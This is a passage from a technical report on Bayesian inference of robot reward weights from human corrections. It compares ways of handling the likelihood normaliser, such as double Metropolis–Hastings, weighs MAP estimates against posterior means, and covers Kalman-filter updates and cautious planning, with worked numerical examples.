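Real features rarely satisfy this. Hoegerman and Losey point out that a person might keep the arm low and the cup level, which gives feature counts near zero, or raise the arm and tilt the cup, which gives large counts. Subtracting a constant from each feature can correct a distribution that is only off-centre. The additive update does something similar, since its score θ·ΔΦ moves the origin to Φ(ξ_r) and then ignores the normaliser. But no alternative to ξ_r scores higher under θ̂, so the counts cannot be symmetric around Φ(ξ_r) unless every alternative scores the same as ξ_r. The restriction to unit vectors also matters, because the normaliser depends on the length of θ. If the counts evenly cover a circle of radius 1 and β = 1, doubling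 the length of θ from 1 to 2 raises the average exponentiated reward from 1.27 to 2.28.

### Estimating it from samples

The sampling approach draws N trajectories uniformly at random and averages their exponentiated rewards:

Z_mean(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i exp(β θ·Φ(ξ_i)).

As N grows, this approaches Z(θ) divided by the volume of the trajectory space, and the volume cancels because it does not depend on θ. With linear rewards, the robot can compute the feature counts of each sample once and reuse them for every θ. It needs to know which trajectories are possible, and what counts as uniform sampling depends on how the designer describes them. For example, sampling joint angles uniformly gives different trajectories from sampling hand positions uniformly.

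A large β makes the estimate unreliable, because most of the integral then comes from a small region around the best trajectory, which a finite sample can miss. Averaging over many runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because Bayes' rule needs 1/Z(θ). As Haran, Kang and Park (2026) note in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, the reciprocal of an unbiased estimate of Z is biased. The bias is upward and largest for weights whose reward has a sharp peak, since their estimates vary most. With few samples, a robot will therefore tend to overrate strong preferences.

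Drawing samples where the reward is high can help. One method that Park and Haran (2017), in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*, review takes samples from the model at some reference weights θ⁰ and estimates the ratio

Z(θ)/Z(θ⁰) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i exp(β(θ − θ⁰)·Φ(ξ_i)).

This works near θ⁰ but can be poor far from it, so they also describe a version that combines samples from several reference points.

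### Replacing it with the maximum

The third option keeps only the best trajectory for each θ:

Z_max(θ) = max_ξ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)).

If the list of trajectories is finite and has a single best one, this approximation becomes exact as β grows, the same limit that gave the max-margin subgradient. Hoegerman and Losey conclude that at large β the maximum is at least as accurate as a finite sample. A sample may omit the best trajectory, whose term dominates Z.

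Their proof approximates the integral with a finite sum, in which every other trajectory scores below the best by a fixed amount. In a continuous space, some trajectories are arbitrarily close to the best, so Z also depends on the width of the peak. Raising β narrows the peaks for all weights by the same factor, so the ratio between their widths stays the same.

A Gaussian with unknown precision shows how much the choice of approximation can matter. Murray and colleagues use it to test samplers because its posterior has a closed form. Here, the trajectory is a single number x and the only feature is −½x². The best choice is x = 0 for every positive θ, so Z_max is always 1, while the true normaliser is proportional to 1/√(βθ). Suppose the prior on θ is exponential with mean 1, and twenty demonstrations have an average squared deviation of 1/β, which is typical of a person with θ = 1. The exact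 posterior mean is 1.0, but using Z_max gives 0.09. The error is the same at every β, because a more rational person also deviates less.

### The cup example at low and high rationality

The table compares the first three methods on Hoegerman and Losey's cup example, where the reward is −5(s + 1) for "horizontal" and −(π/2 − s) for "vertical". It gives the robot's belief in "horizontal" after a person demonstrates an angle s. The sampling column uses the average positions of ten random draws, which divide the range into eleven equal parts.

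| β | Angle shown | Exact | Ignore | Ten samples | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86% | 15% | 87% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 74% | 8% | 76% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 65% | 5% | 67% | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 99.99% | below 0.01% | above 99.99% | 99.96% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 88% | below 0.01% | 98% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 7% | below 0.01% | 34% | 2% |

The error from ignoring the normaliser grows with β, because β multiplies the difference between the best rewards that each hypothesis allows. The error from ten samples rises from 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points as β goes from 0.5 to 5, while the error from the maximum falls from 16 to 3.4, averaged over all angles the person could show. Hoegerman and Losey likewise found that sampling is better for noisy people and the maximum for consistent ones. They add that the point at which the maximum becomes better depends on the problem.

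Real random samples are less well placed than the ten in the table. At β = 5, about 63% of the normaliser for "horizontal" comes from angles below 0.04 radians, and ten random angles have a 77% chance of missing that range entirely.

The maximum also has an error that persists as β grows. The peak for "vertical" is five times as wide as the peak for "horizontal", so at large β the maximum understates the odds of "horizontal" by a factor of five. This hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming, as at s = 0. But at s = π/12, about 0.26 radians, the exact belief in "horizontal" approaches 83% as β grows, while the maximum gives 50% at every β. A higher β only narrows the range of angles around this point where the error is noticeable.

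### Cancelling it with double Metropolis–Hastings

A Metropolis–Hastings sampler proposes a nearby value θ′ and accepts or rejects it using the ratio of the two posterior values, in which the factor Z(θ)/Z(θ′) remains. The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues gets rid of this factor by simulating what a person with the proposed weights might have done. For one demonstration ξ_h and symmetric proposals, each iteration has three steps:

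1. Propose new weights θ′ near the current θ.
2. Draw an auxiliary trajectory ξ′ from the noisily rational model with weights θ′.
3. Accept θ′ with probability min(1, a), where

a = [P(θ′)/P(θ)] exp(β(θ′ − θ)·[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ′)]).

If the robot rejects θ′, it records θ again. The part of a that contains ξ′ is exp(β(θ − θ′)·Φ(ξ′)), whose average over draws of ξ′ is exactly Z(θ)/Z(θ′). One draw is a very noisy estimate of this ratio, but the algorithm still samples from the exact posterior. To see why, multiply the posterior probability of θ by the probability of drawing ξ′ and accepting the move. Up to a constant, the result is

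min[P(θ)P(ξ_h | θ)P(ξ′ | θ′), P(θ′)P(ξ_h | θ′)P(ξ′ | θ)].

Swapping θ and θ′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the posterior is stable.

The noise slows the sampler. It can reject even a much better θ′ if the auxiliary trajectory ξ′ is very improbable under the current weights θ. Murray and colleagues reduce such rejections by adding intermediate steps that make ξ′ gradually more probable under θ.

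A robot usually cannot draw ξ′ exactly. Double Metropolis–Hastings, which Liang proposed in 2010, therefore generates it with a second sampler inside the first. Hoegerman and Losey's inner sampler starts from one of the person's demonstrations and repeatedly proposes a nearby trajectory. It accepts each proposal with probability min(1, exp(β θ′·[Φ(new) − Φ(old)])) and returns the last trajectory as ξ′. These probabilities do not involve Z because θ′ stays fixed.

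### The rule for several demonstrations

For K independent demonstrations, Hoegerman and Losey print a rule that draws one auxiliary trajectory and uses it K times. The exponent in a becomes

β(θ′ − θ)·[Σ_i Φ(ξ_i) − KΦ(ξ′)].

The normalisers do cancel from this formula, but the balance between moves no longer holds. The exchange algorithm requires a replacement for the whole data set, and Murray and colleagues accordingly draw N independent values in their test with N observations. The correct exponent uses a separate auxiliary trajectory ξ′_i for each demonstration:

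β(θ′ − θ)·Σ_i [Φ(ξ_i) − Φ(ξ′_i)].

Suppose a person chooses between a high path with feature count 0 and a low path with feature count 1. The weight is either 0 or 2, with equal prior probability, and β = 1. If the person chooses the low path three times, the exact probability of a weight of 2 is 84.5%. The printed rule gives 66.6%, even when the auxiliary trajectory is an exact draw. After ten low choices, the exact probability is 99.7%, but the printed rule gives 66.7%.

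The printed rule stops learning here because it accepts moves from 2 to 0 too often. A person with weight 0 takes the low path half the time. Whenever the single auxiliary trajectory is the low path, it matches all of the demonstrations, and the sampler accepts the move. The sampler therefore returns to 0 at least half the time, however strong the evidence against it. With separate draws, all K auxiliary trajectories would have to be the low path to match all of the demonstrations.

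The example exaggerates the problem for continuous weights because its sampler has to jump between two distant values. When the proposed steps are very small, only the average feature counts of the auxiliary trajectory affect the result, and repeating one draw gives the correct average. The printed rule therefore approaches the exact posterior as its steps shrink, but small steps make it explore the posterior slowly. Drawing K trajectories avoids this trade-off but requires K inner runs per proposal.

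### What an imperfect inner sampler costs

If the inner sampler takes no steps, ξ′ is the demonstration. With one demonstration, the feature difference is then zero and a reduces to P(θ′)/P(θ), so the outer sampler returns the prior. An inner run that stays close to its starting point will also tend to understate the evidence from the demonstration.

Park and Haran explain that double Metropolis–Hastings is inexact for any finite inner run, however long the outer run is. They suggest setting the number of inner steps to a multiple of the data size, such as five times, then doubling that number to check that the results barely change. If we measure size by the number of trajectory coordinates, an arm with 140 coordinates would need about 700 inner steps for each proposed θ. Hoegerman and Losey report that their method took only 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of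 iterations, but they measured this on the cup example, where a trajectory is a single angle.

*Noisy Monte Carlo* (Alquier, Friel and colleagues, 2014) bounds the error from using an approximate acceptance ratio. In the simplest case, the exact sampler's distance from the posterior shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. The approximate sampler's eventual distance from the posterior is then at most the average error in the acceptance ratio divided by that fraction. If the fraction is 1%, an average error of 0.001 can shift the result by up to 0.1. A sampler that converges slowly therefore needs a more accurate inner run. The paper warns that the condition on the exact sampler is usually hard to verify.

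Common convergence checks are little help because an inexact sampler can converge to the wrong distribution. Haran and colleagues recommend double Metropolis–Hastings, which is inexact, because it is efficient and fairly easy to implement, but they pair it with a diagnostic designed for inexact samplers.

### Simulations and user study

Hoegerman and Losey tested all four methods in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm pushed a box, closed a door or poured coffee. Each task had two features. For each task, they simulated 100 people with randomly drawn true weights, and each person gave three demonstrations. They ran the test with noisy people (β = 5) and consistent ones (β = 25), and measured the distance between the true weights and the mean of the robot's estimate.

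Ignoring the normaliser gave the largest error in every task, and double Metropolis–Hastings gave the smallest at both values of β. For the box task at β = 5, double Metropolis–Hastings did significantly better than ignoring the normaliser (t(99) = 7.8), sampling (t(99) = 3.0) and the maximum (t(99) = 3.7). Distance from the true weights is an indirect measure of how well a method approximates the posterior, since even the exact posterior mean would be off after three demonstrations. But when the simulated people come from the robot's own prior and model, the exact posterior mean has the lowest average squared error of any estimate, so a consistently smaller error is reasonable evidence of a better approximation. If the simulations used the printed acceptance rule, separate auxiliary trajectories might improve the results further.

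In the user study, ten people corrected a real robot arm in three tasks with three or four features each. In every task they taught three different objectives, after watching the ideal motion for each. Hoegerman and Losey then ran the competing methods on the recorded corrections, so all of the methods had the same evidence. However, the study could not show how people would have reacted to what each method learned.

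They also compared treating the corrections as independent with a dependent model that, like the sequence model of Li and colleagues, scores them all together:

Σ_{i≥2} [θ·Φ(ξ_i) − ‖ξ_i − ξ_{i−1}‖²].

The dependent model produced more accurate weights overall (F(1,29) = 10.1). Hoegerman and Losey give p < 0.001, but that F-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0035. The 29 degrees of freedom also suggest that the test treated the 30 combinations of person and task as independent. The advantage is still plausible, because people often used one correction to fix mistakes in the previous one.

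Under the dependent model, double Metropolis–Hastings led to lower error and regret than each alternative (p < 0.001). The problem with repeated auxiliary trajectories need not arise here, because the sampler can draw one auxiliary sequence to match the one observed sequence.

### Newer samplers and variational methods

Some recent samplers avoid the accept-or-reject step. *Two-Loop Stochastic Mirror Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling* (2026) uses simulation to estimate the gradient of log Z(θ), which for a linear reward is β times the average feature counts under θ. A basic Langevin sampler then repeats the step

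θ ← θ + (ε/2)[∇log P(θ) + β Σ_i (Φ(ξ_i) − E_θ[Φ(ξ)])] + √ε × noise,

where ε is the step size, E_θ is the average under the noisily rational model, and the noise is standard Gaussian. The additive update resembles this step, with Φ(ξ_r) in place of the average and no noise. The noise is what makes θ wander over the posterior instead of settling at a single estimate. In the paper's test on a model of count data, the exchange algorithm accepted a reasonable share of proposals only when its steps were small, and it explored slowly. Langevin methods have their own errors, though. Alquier and colleagues point out that both a finite step size and an estimated gradient move the samples away from the posterior.

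The inner loop can also be avoided in some models. *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) constructs an unbiased estimate of negative powers of the normaliser, such as 1/Z(θ)^K, and uses it in an exact sampler. The estimate uses samples from a simpler model whose variables are independent. The experiments use the Ising model, a grid of interacting binary variables. It is an open question whether independent waypoints would be a good enough starting point for a robot's trajectories.

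Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and adjust its parameters until it is close to the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian distribution over action values. It models a person as choosing one action at a time, so each normaliser is an easily computed sum over the available actions. Relating action values to rewards is harder, and working with action values directly avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward. The method scaled to Atari games with raw pixels as input, where it performed about as well as a leading method that learns a point estimate.

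*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also fits a distribution over rewards while keeping it close to a prior. But it measures fit by how often the learned rewards violate a dominance condition rather than by the likelihood of the person's choices, so the spread of its distribution is not directly comparable with that of a posterior under the noisily rational model.

### Testing on a small problem

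Before using any of these methods on a robot, a designer can test it on a version of the task small enough to solve exactly. Suppose a path has five waypoints and the mug can be at seven heights at each, giving 7⁵ = 16,807 possible paths. With two features and a grid of 41 values for each weight, the exact normalisers require about 28 million exponentials, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds. The designer can then calculate the exact posterior at every grid point and run the approximation on the same grid.

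The test should cover several values of β and several numbers of demonstrations, because these affect the methods differently. For each setting, the designer draws true weights from the prior, draws demonstrations from the list with the model's probabilities, and computes both posteriors. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two posteriors gives a distance from 0 to 1. Comparing the paths the robot would choose under each is also useful, since some errors in the posterior don't affect the plan.

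Bajgar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 100 random 8×8 grid worlds, using long sampling runs as the reference. They measured how often 90% credible intervals contained the true reward, which should be 90% of the time. The rate was 89% for the reference sampler and 90% for their own method. It was only 52% for AVRIL, an older variational method, even though they had tuned AVRIL to match the reference on separate problems. AVRIL's estimates were far too confident, which might not have been visible from a comparison of average rewards alone.

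For double Metropolis–Hastings, the designer can first draw the auxiliary trajectories directly from the list of paths. If the result differs from the exact posterior after a long run, the acceptance rule or its code is wrong, as in the two-path example above. The designer can then replace the direct draws with the inner sampler to find out how many steps it needs.

Agreement on a small problem doesn't show whether people choose in a noisily rational way, and it may not carry over to a larger problem. Repeating the test with three, four and five waypoints shows how quickly the error grows. If the good trajectories occupy a tenth of the range in each coordinate, about ten of 100 uniform samples will be good when there is one coordinate, but getting about ten good samples with five coordinates takes a million.

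## Deciding when one estimate is enough and when to keep a distribution

After computing a posterior over θ, exactly or approximately, a robot still has to act on it. Some decisions depend only on the average of θ, but in others the robot should behave differently under two posteriors with the same average.

### When the mean is enough

When the reward is linear in θ, expected reward depends only on the posterior mean, so a robot that plans with the mean picks the same trajectory as one that averages over the whole posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises expected reward therefore ignores all the uncertainty in the posterior.

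Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for environments in which actions have uncertain results. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. For a given policy, the visits do not depend on the reward function, so the policy's mean value over the possible reward functions equals its value under the mean reward. The best policy for the mean reward therefore minimises the expected loss.

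Ramachandran and Amir state that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes the expected value of every norm of the losses at different starting states, but their proof covers only the sum of those losses. A designer who cares about the worst starting state also needs to know whether large losses at different states occur under the same reward function. This doesn't matter for a robot that always starts in the same state.

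The mean of a parameter is not enough if the reward is nonlinear in that parameter. Suppose a robot is placing a mug for a person who loses 1 unit of reward for every centimetre between the mug and their preferred height. The robot believes the preferred height is 10 cm with probability 0.6 and 30 cm with probability 0.4. Placing the mug at the mean height of 18 cm gives an expected loss of 9.6, while placing it at 10 cm gives an expected loss of 8. The robot should therefore average the reward functions for the two heights instead of averaging the heights.

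The result also assumes that the robot's choice does not affect what it learns later. In the earlier example with four stretches of path, hesitating was worthwhile only because the person's reaction would resolve the uncertainty.

The additive update stores a MAP estimate, which is also the posterior mean under the update's assumptions, because a linear log-likelihood and a Gaussian prior give a Gaussian posterior. With the exact normaliser, the posterior can be skewed, so the two can differ. In the first section's example, the MAP estimate was 1 and the mean was 1.59, and the robot that planned with the MAP estimate lost 0.29 of expected reward.

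### Choi and Kim's case for the mode

Choi and Kim argue against summarizing the posterior by its mean. The mean averages over every reward function, including infinitely many that do not fit the demonstrations, so the resulting plan can contradict what the expert did. The MAP estimate is a single reward function that fits the demonstrations well.

They illustrate this with five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, so the expert always tries to move right. The robot sees the expert's action in every state and has to infer the two end rewards. With the posterior mean, the best action in the leftmost state is the one that returns there, whereas the MAP estimate reproduces the expert's policy.

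The prior in this example favours the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim centre a bell curve with a variance of 1 on each true reward and restrict both rewards to between 0 and 1. This truncation leaves the prior's mode at the true rewards, (0.1, 1), but moves its mean to about (0.47, 0.54). However, the MAP estimate also reproduces the expert's policy under a uniform prior, so the prior is not the whole explanation.

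The assumed noise explains the rest. Choi and Kim show that the rewards under which a given policy is optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities. These rewards therefore form a convex region, which contains the average of any points in it. The posterior mean can fall outside this region only if the posterior gives substantial probability to rewards outside it, which happens under a model in which the expert makes mistakes.

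A posterior with two peaks illustrates the consequence. Suppose the mug's high path has a closeness count of 0 and its low path has a count of 1. The person either slightly prefers the high path (θ = −1) or strongly prefers the low one (θ = 3), with equal prior probability. The rationality β is 0.25, and the person chooses the high path once.

The posterior probability of θ = −1 is now 0.64, so a robot that plans with the MAP estimate takes the high path. The posterior mean is 0.45, so a robot that plans with the mean takes the low path, which contradicts the only choice it has seen. Even so, the low path has the smaller expected loss, 0.64 against 1.09. This is because a person with θ = 3 would choose the high path 32% of the time at this level of rationality, and wrongly overruling the person's choice causes a smaller loss than missing a strong preference.

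If the person chooses the high path a second time, the mean falls just below zero and the two robots agree. With β = 1, they agree after one choice. Choi and Kim's objection therefore applies when a designer sets β too low for a careful person. If β is right, a plan that contradicts a demonstration may still be the best available.

Two peaks are less common than this example may suggest. With linear rewards over whole trajectories, log Z(θ) is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave and a Gaussian prior gives a posterior with a single peak. A second peak requires a different prior or likelihood, such as a likelihood that allows for irrelevant corrections. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood uses action values, which are not linear in the reward. They expect several peaks, so they consider the mean more representative than the MAP estimate.

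Ramachandran and Amir's posterior would also be a poor test of the MAP estimate, because it treats the likelihood's normaliser as a constant. The normaliser depends on the reward, and Choi and Kim keep it in their posterior. Without it, and with a uniform prior, the mode gives every state the highest allowed reward, whatever the expert did.

### Their experiments

Choi and Kim compared the two estimates in grid worlds, using the same prior and likelihood for both. The table gives the value lost by the resulting plans.

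| Grid and number of features | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The MAP estimate did better in seven of the eight comparisons. It was also consistently better at recovering the weights with the Gaussian prior, but with the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four problems. This contradicts Choi and Kim's statement that the MAP estimate was consistently better at recovering the weights.

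If the true weights come from the robot's prior and the expert follows its likelihood, no other estimate can do better on average than the exact posterior mean. The Gaussian-prior results must therefore have another explanation. The expert in these experiments acted optimally, while the likelihood allowed for mistakes. The sampler also took far longer to converge than the MAP optimiser, and Choi and Kim report no means for the largest problems. Each figure averages only ten sets of demonstrations.

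In a simulated car race, both estimates overestimated how much an expert valued speed. The true weight was 0.10, the MAP estimate was 0.29 and the mean was 0.32. The small difference between the estimates noticeably changed the driving. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, the car with the MAP estimate in 25 and the car with the mean in 33. The car with the mean took longest because it stayed on the track to collect more reward for speed. Together, the experiments are a good reason to prefer a well-optimised MAP estimate to a mean from a slow sampler with a doubtful β, but they do not show that the mode is the better summary of a correct posterior.

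### Decisions that need more than one value

A weight of zero can mean that a feature does not matter or that nobody has tested it. The missing lava penalty in the section on written rewards is an example of the second case. Suppose two features have weights with a posterior mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. A plan that adds one unit of the first feature has a 95% chance of earning at least −0.16 from it. For the second feature, that bound is −1.64.

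*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) computes bounds of this kind from posterior samples. The method learns from comparisons between pairs of demonstrations, so each normaliser has only two terms and the robot does no planning during inference. It draws 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues use the bounds to rank policies by risk as well as average reward, and to detect reward hacking.

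A single estimate also merges rival explanations. Losey and O'Malley describe a person who pushes a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop near a table. A robot that keeps only its best estimate learns to avoid both the laptop and the table, although the person may be happy for it to cross the table. Ngui and colleagues add that such a push lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture, so the robot has even more possible reasons for the correction to consider. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes more generally that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

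Replacing a distribution over reward weights with its mean can discard information the robot needs to decide whether to ask a question. Suppose the laptop and table weights are (−2, 0) or (0, −2) with equal probability, so their mean is (−1, −1). The robot must cross one of the two or take a detour with a reward of −1.5. Crossing either without asking has an expected reward of −1. If the robot first asks which one matters, it can cross the other for a reward of 0, so the answer is worth 1. If the weights were known to be (−1, −1), the mean would be the same, but the answer would be worth nothing.

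The robot can capture most of this benefit by replacing the full distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Under the Gaussian, the value of the answer is 0.80. Its negative correlation means that if one object matters more, the other matters less. But its most probable pair of weights is (−1, −1), which is inconsistent with both explanations.

Oh and Iyengar repeat Choi and Kim's argument for the MAP estimate but still learn a distribution, because their system flags unusual behaviour and false alarms are harmful. When the reward is too uncertain, the system can pass the case to a person.

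### A variance that never shrinks

A robot also needs to know how much to trust the next correction. As the derivation of the additive update showed, the variance of its approximate posterior stays at α however many corrections arrive, because each one adds only a linear term to the log-posterior. The variance is the same for a weight people correct every day and one they have never corrected, so the robot cannot use it to decide where to be careful.

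The one-dimensional example shows how much accuracy the robot loses by keeping its step constant. The calculation from here through the comparison with a drifting weight is original to this report. As before, the reward is R = −½x² + θx, with λ = α = 1, and the robot replans after every correction, so x_r = θ̂. Under the exact model, a person with weight θ moves the robot to a position with mean (θ + 2x_r)/3 and variance 1/3.

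Write e for the error θ̂ − θ and ε for the random part of the correction. The feature difference is ΔΦ = −e/3 + ε, so the additive update changes the error to

e′ = (2/3)e + ε.

In the long run the error variance V must satisfy V = (4/9)V + 1/3, which gives V = 0.6. Each correction adds 1/3 to the inverse variance of the exact posterior, which starts at 1, so after 30 corrections the variance is 1/(1 + 30/3) ≈ 0.09. The table assumes that θ comes from the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

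| Corrections | Variance under the linear likelihood | Actual error variance of the additive update | Exact posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The additive update does almost as well as exact inference after one correction and then stops improving. A robot that plans with θ̂ loses ½(θ̂ − θ)² of reward, so its average loss settles at 0.30 with the additive update, compared with 0.045 for exact inference after 30 corrections. Reducing the learning rate to 0.1 lowers the long-run variance to 0.05, but the variance is still 0.175 after 30 corrections because the robot learns so slowly.

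Exact inference takes a large step first and smaller ones later. Its n-th update is

θ̂ ← θ̂ + [3/(3 + n)]ΔΦ,

so the step size is 0.75 at the first correction and 0.09 at the thirtieth. With one weight, the robot could get all of this benefit by counting its corrections. With several weights it needs a matrix, as in the preconditioned update, because people test some features more than others.

Shrinking steps are right only if θ stays the same. If the person's weight changes by a random amount with variance 0.5 between corrections, the best long-run step size in this example is 1, and the posterior variance also settles at 1. The additive update with α = 1 is then the right rule, and its constant variance is accurate. A designer who keeps a constant learning rate is in effect assuming that people's preferences keep changing.

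### A Kalman filter for corrections

Losey and O'Malley build both possibilities into one method. They model the weights as nearly constant, and the feature counts of a correction as those of the best trajectory plus noise:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + m_t, with m_t drawn from a Gaussian of covariance M,

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ_t)) + n_t, with n_t drawn from a Gaussian of covariance N.

Here ξ*(θ) is the best trajectory under θ. The filter stores the estimate θ̂ and its covariance P. It also needs the matrix C = ∂Φ(ξ*(θ))/∂θ at θ̂, which describes how the feature counts of the best trajectory respond to the weights. After each correction, it computes

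G = (P + M)Cᵀ[C(P + M)Cᵀ + N]⁻¹,

θ̂ ← θ̂ + GΔΦ,

P ← (I − GC)(P + M).

The best trajectory under θ̂ is the robot's plan ξ_r, so the difference between observed and predicted feature counts is ΔΦ. The gain G is large for weights the robot is unsure about and small when corrections are noisy.

For example, a robot may be nearly certain of its first weight and unsure of its second, with variances of 0.01 and 1. Its estimates are (0.9, 0) and the true weights are (1, −1). A person tries to reduce the second feature and accidentally reduces the first as well, giving ΔΦ = (−0.4, −0.4). If C and N are identity matrices and there is no drift, the filter moves the estimates to (0.896, −0.2). An additive update with α = 0.25, about the average of the filter's two gains, moves them to (0.8, −0.1). The accident barely changes the filter's first estimate because that weight's variance is small, and this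 doesn't require inferring which feature the person meant to change.

Storing P takes little memory. It is a symmetric matrix, with six distinct entries for three features and 1,275 for 50. Computing C takes more work, because the robot has to calculate how its best trajectory would change with each weight.

### Choosing environments and planning with caution

The formula for P does not contain the correction, so the robot can calculate how uncertain it will be after a correction before the person makes it. Losey and O'Malley use this for active learning. The robot chooses the environment for the correction by picking the start position, or the layout of a virtual scene, that gives the smallest P, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

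In a good environment, a small change in θ would change the best trajectory a lot. With one weight, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, an environment with C = 1 lowers the variance to 0.5, while one with C = 0.1 lowers it only to 0.99. In simulations, the robot learned nothing from a laptop far from its path. It chose to start between the laptop and the table when it was equally unsure about both, and closer to the table when it was less sure about the table.

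After the person stops giving corrections, the robot can use P to plan cautiously. With k features, Losey and O'Malley form 2k + 1 candidate weight vectors: θ̂ itself, and θ̂ plus or minus each column of the matrix square root of P. The robot looks for the trajectory with the best worst-case reward over these candidates. The number of candidates is fixed for a given k, whereas with random posterior samples the plan can become more cautious just because a designer drew more of them.

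Finding that trajectory is hard for a robot arm, so the robot solves a simpler problem with the order of optimization reversed. It finds the best achievable reward for each candidate, selects the candidate for which this reward is lowest, and plans for that candidate alone. In simulation, the robot avoided features it was unsure about, and when it had little uncertainty, its path was almost the same as an ordinary plan.

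However, the reversal can remove the protection. Suppose the estimated weights are 0 for crossing a table and −0.1 for crossing a laptop, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a detour has a reward of −0.5. The worst-case rewards are −1 for the table, −1.1 for the laptop and −0.5 for the detour, so a cautious robot should take the detour. The simplified problem instead selects the candidate whose best route earns the least reward. That candidate gives the table a weight of −1, and its best route crosses the laptop. The robot therefore takes the route with the lowest worst-case reward, because the reversed problem does not require a route to be acceptable under several candidates.

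### How the filter performed in simulation

Losey and O'Malley simulated an arm carrying coffee in 48 environments that varied the start position and the locations of the laptop and table. The true weights were (1, −1). They compared the additive update, the filter, and the filter with active learning. The first two ran 100 times each with random environments. The active learner always made the same choices, so it ran once.

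The simulated person moved only the waypoint furthest from where they wanted it, which broke the filter's assumption that people aim for the best trajectory with Gaussian errors. In a test starting from estimates of (0, 0) with equal uncertainty, the filter still had lower weight error and regret than the additive update. Active learning helped most in a second test, where the robot started with a good estimate of one weight and a poor one of the other.

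In these tests, Losey and O'Malley set the additive update's learning rate α at each iteration to the average of the diagonal entries of the filter's gain. Any shrinking of the filter's steps therefore carried over to the additive update, and the filter's advantage came from treating directions differently. In the second test, the filter was also set up with information about which weight was uncertain. An additive update with a separate learning rate for each weight could have used the same information.

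Lower regret does not show that P was accurate, and partial corrections can make P far too small. In the one-dimensional example with C = 1, let P start at 1, with a noise variance of 1 and no drift, and suppose a person with weight 1.5 always closes exactly a third of the gap. After 30 corrections, the filter's estimate is 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the true weight is almost three standard deviations away. This happens because the filter treats each partial correction as a noisy report of the person's ideal position, and its gain shrinks before the estimate reaches the true weight.

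A drift variance of 0.1 largely fixes this. The estimate reaches 1.43, and the standard deviation stays at 0.52. Losey and O'Malley justify drift by saying that people may not know exactly what they want, but it also protects the filter against a wrong model of corrections. The more direct solution is to model partial corrections, as the effort penalty does in the preconditioned update.

The filter also relies on a local linear approximation. If a slightly different weight would send the robot round the other side of an obstacle, the feature counts jump and C does not describe the change. In their simulations, Losey and O'Malley used an unscented filter, which uses plans for several nearby weight vectors instead of a derivative but still summarises the result as one Gaussian.

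### A full belief against a point estimate

Losey and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between keeping a belief and keeping one estimate. As described earlier, the robot with a full belief had a normalised regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the robot with a MAP estimate. They also ran the task with a simulated person who guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. The robot with the full belief again learned faster, and the person had to correct it at one fewer time step.

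The task could not show how useful it is to keep a distribution, because θ was either 0 or 1. A belief over two values is a single probability, so both robots stored one number and had no separate variance or correlation to keep. The comparison was therefore between updating that number by Bayes' rule and updating it by adding a multiple of ΔΦ.

Because the learning rate was tuned, the two rules agreed after the first correction. The initial probability of θ = 1 was 0.1. If each correction is four times as likely under θ = 1 as under θ = 0, Bayes' rule raises this probability to 0.31, 0.64 and 0.88. An additive rule with the same starting value and first step gives 0.31, 0.52 and 0.72 if the feature differences are equal. The gap of 0.07 in regret therefore suggests that the additive formula works acceptably in a simple task with a well-chosen learning rate, but it is weak evidence about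 a robot with several continuous weights.

### When no hypothesis fits

When all the hypotheses are wrong, a full posterior can be narrow and misleading, because Bayes' rule still divides a total probability of 1 among them. For example, a person may want x = 2 when a laptop stands on one side and x = −2 when it stands on the other, but the robot has no feature for the laptop. If the two situations alternate, the exact posterior in the one-dimensional example stays centred near 0. After 30 corrections its variance is 0.09, the same as for a person with one consistent wish, although x = 2 and x = −2 are both more than six standard deviations from the centre.

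The same is true of the Kalman filter. P depends on the corrections only through the plans they lead to, so a surprising correction does not increase the filter's uncertainty. This made active learning easy, but it also means P measures how much evidence the robot has received, not how well the evidence fits.

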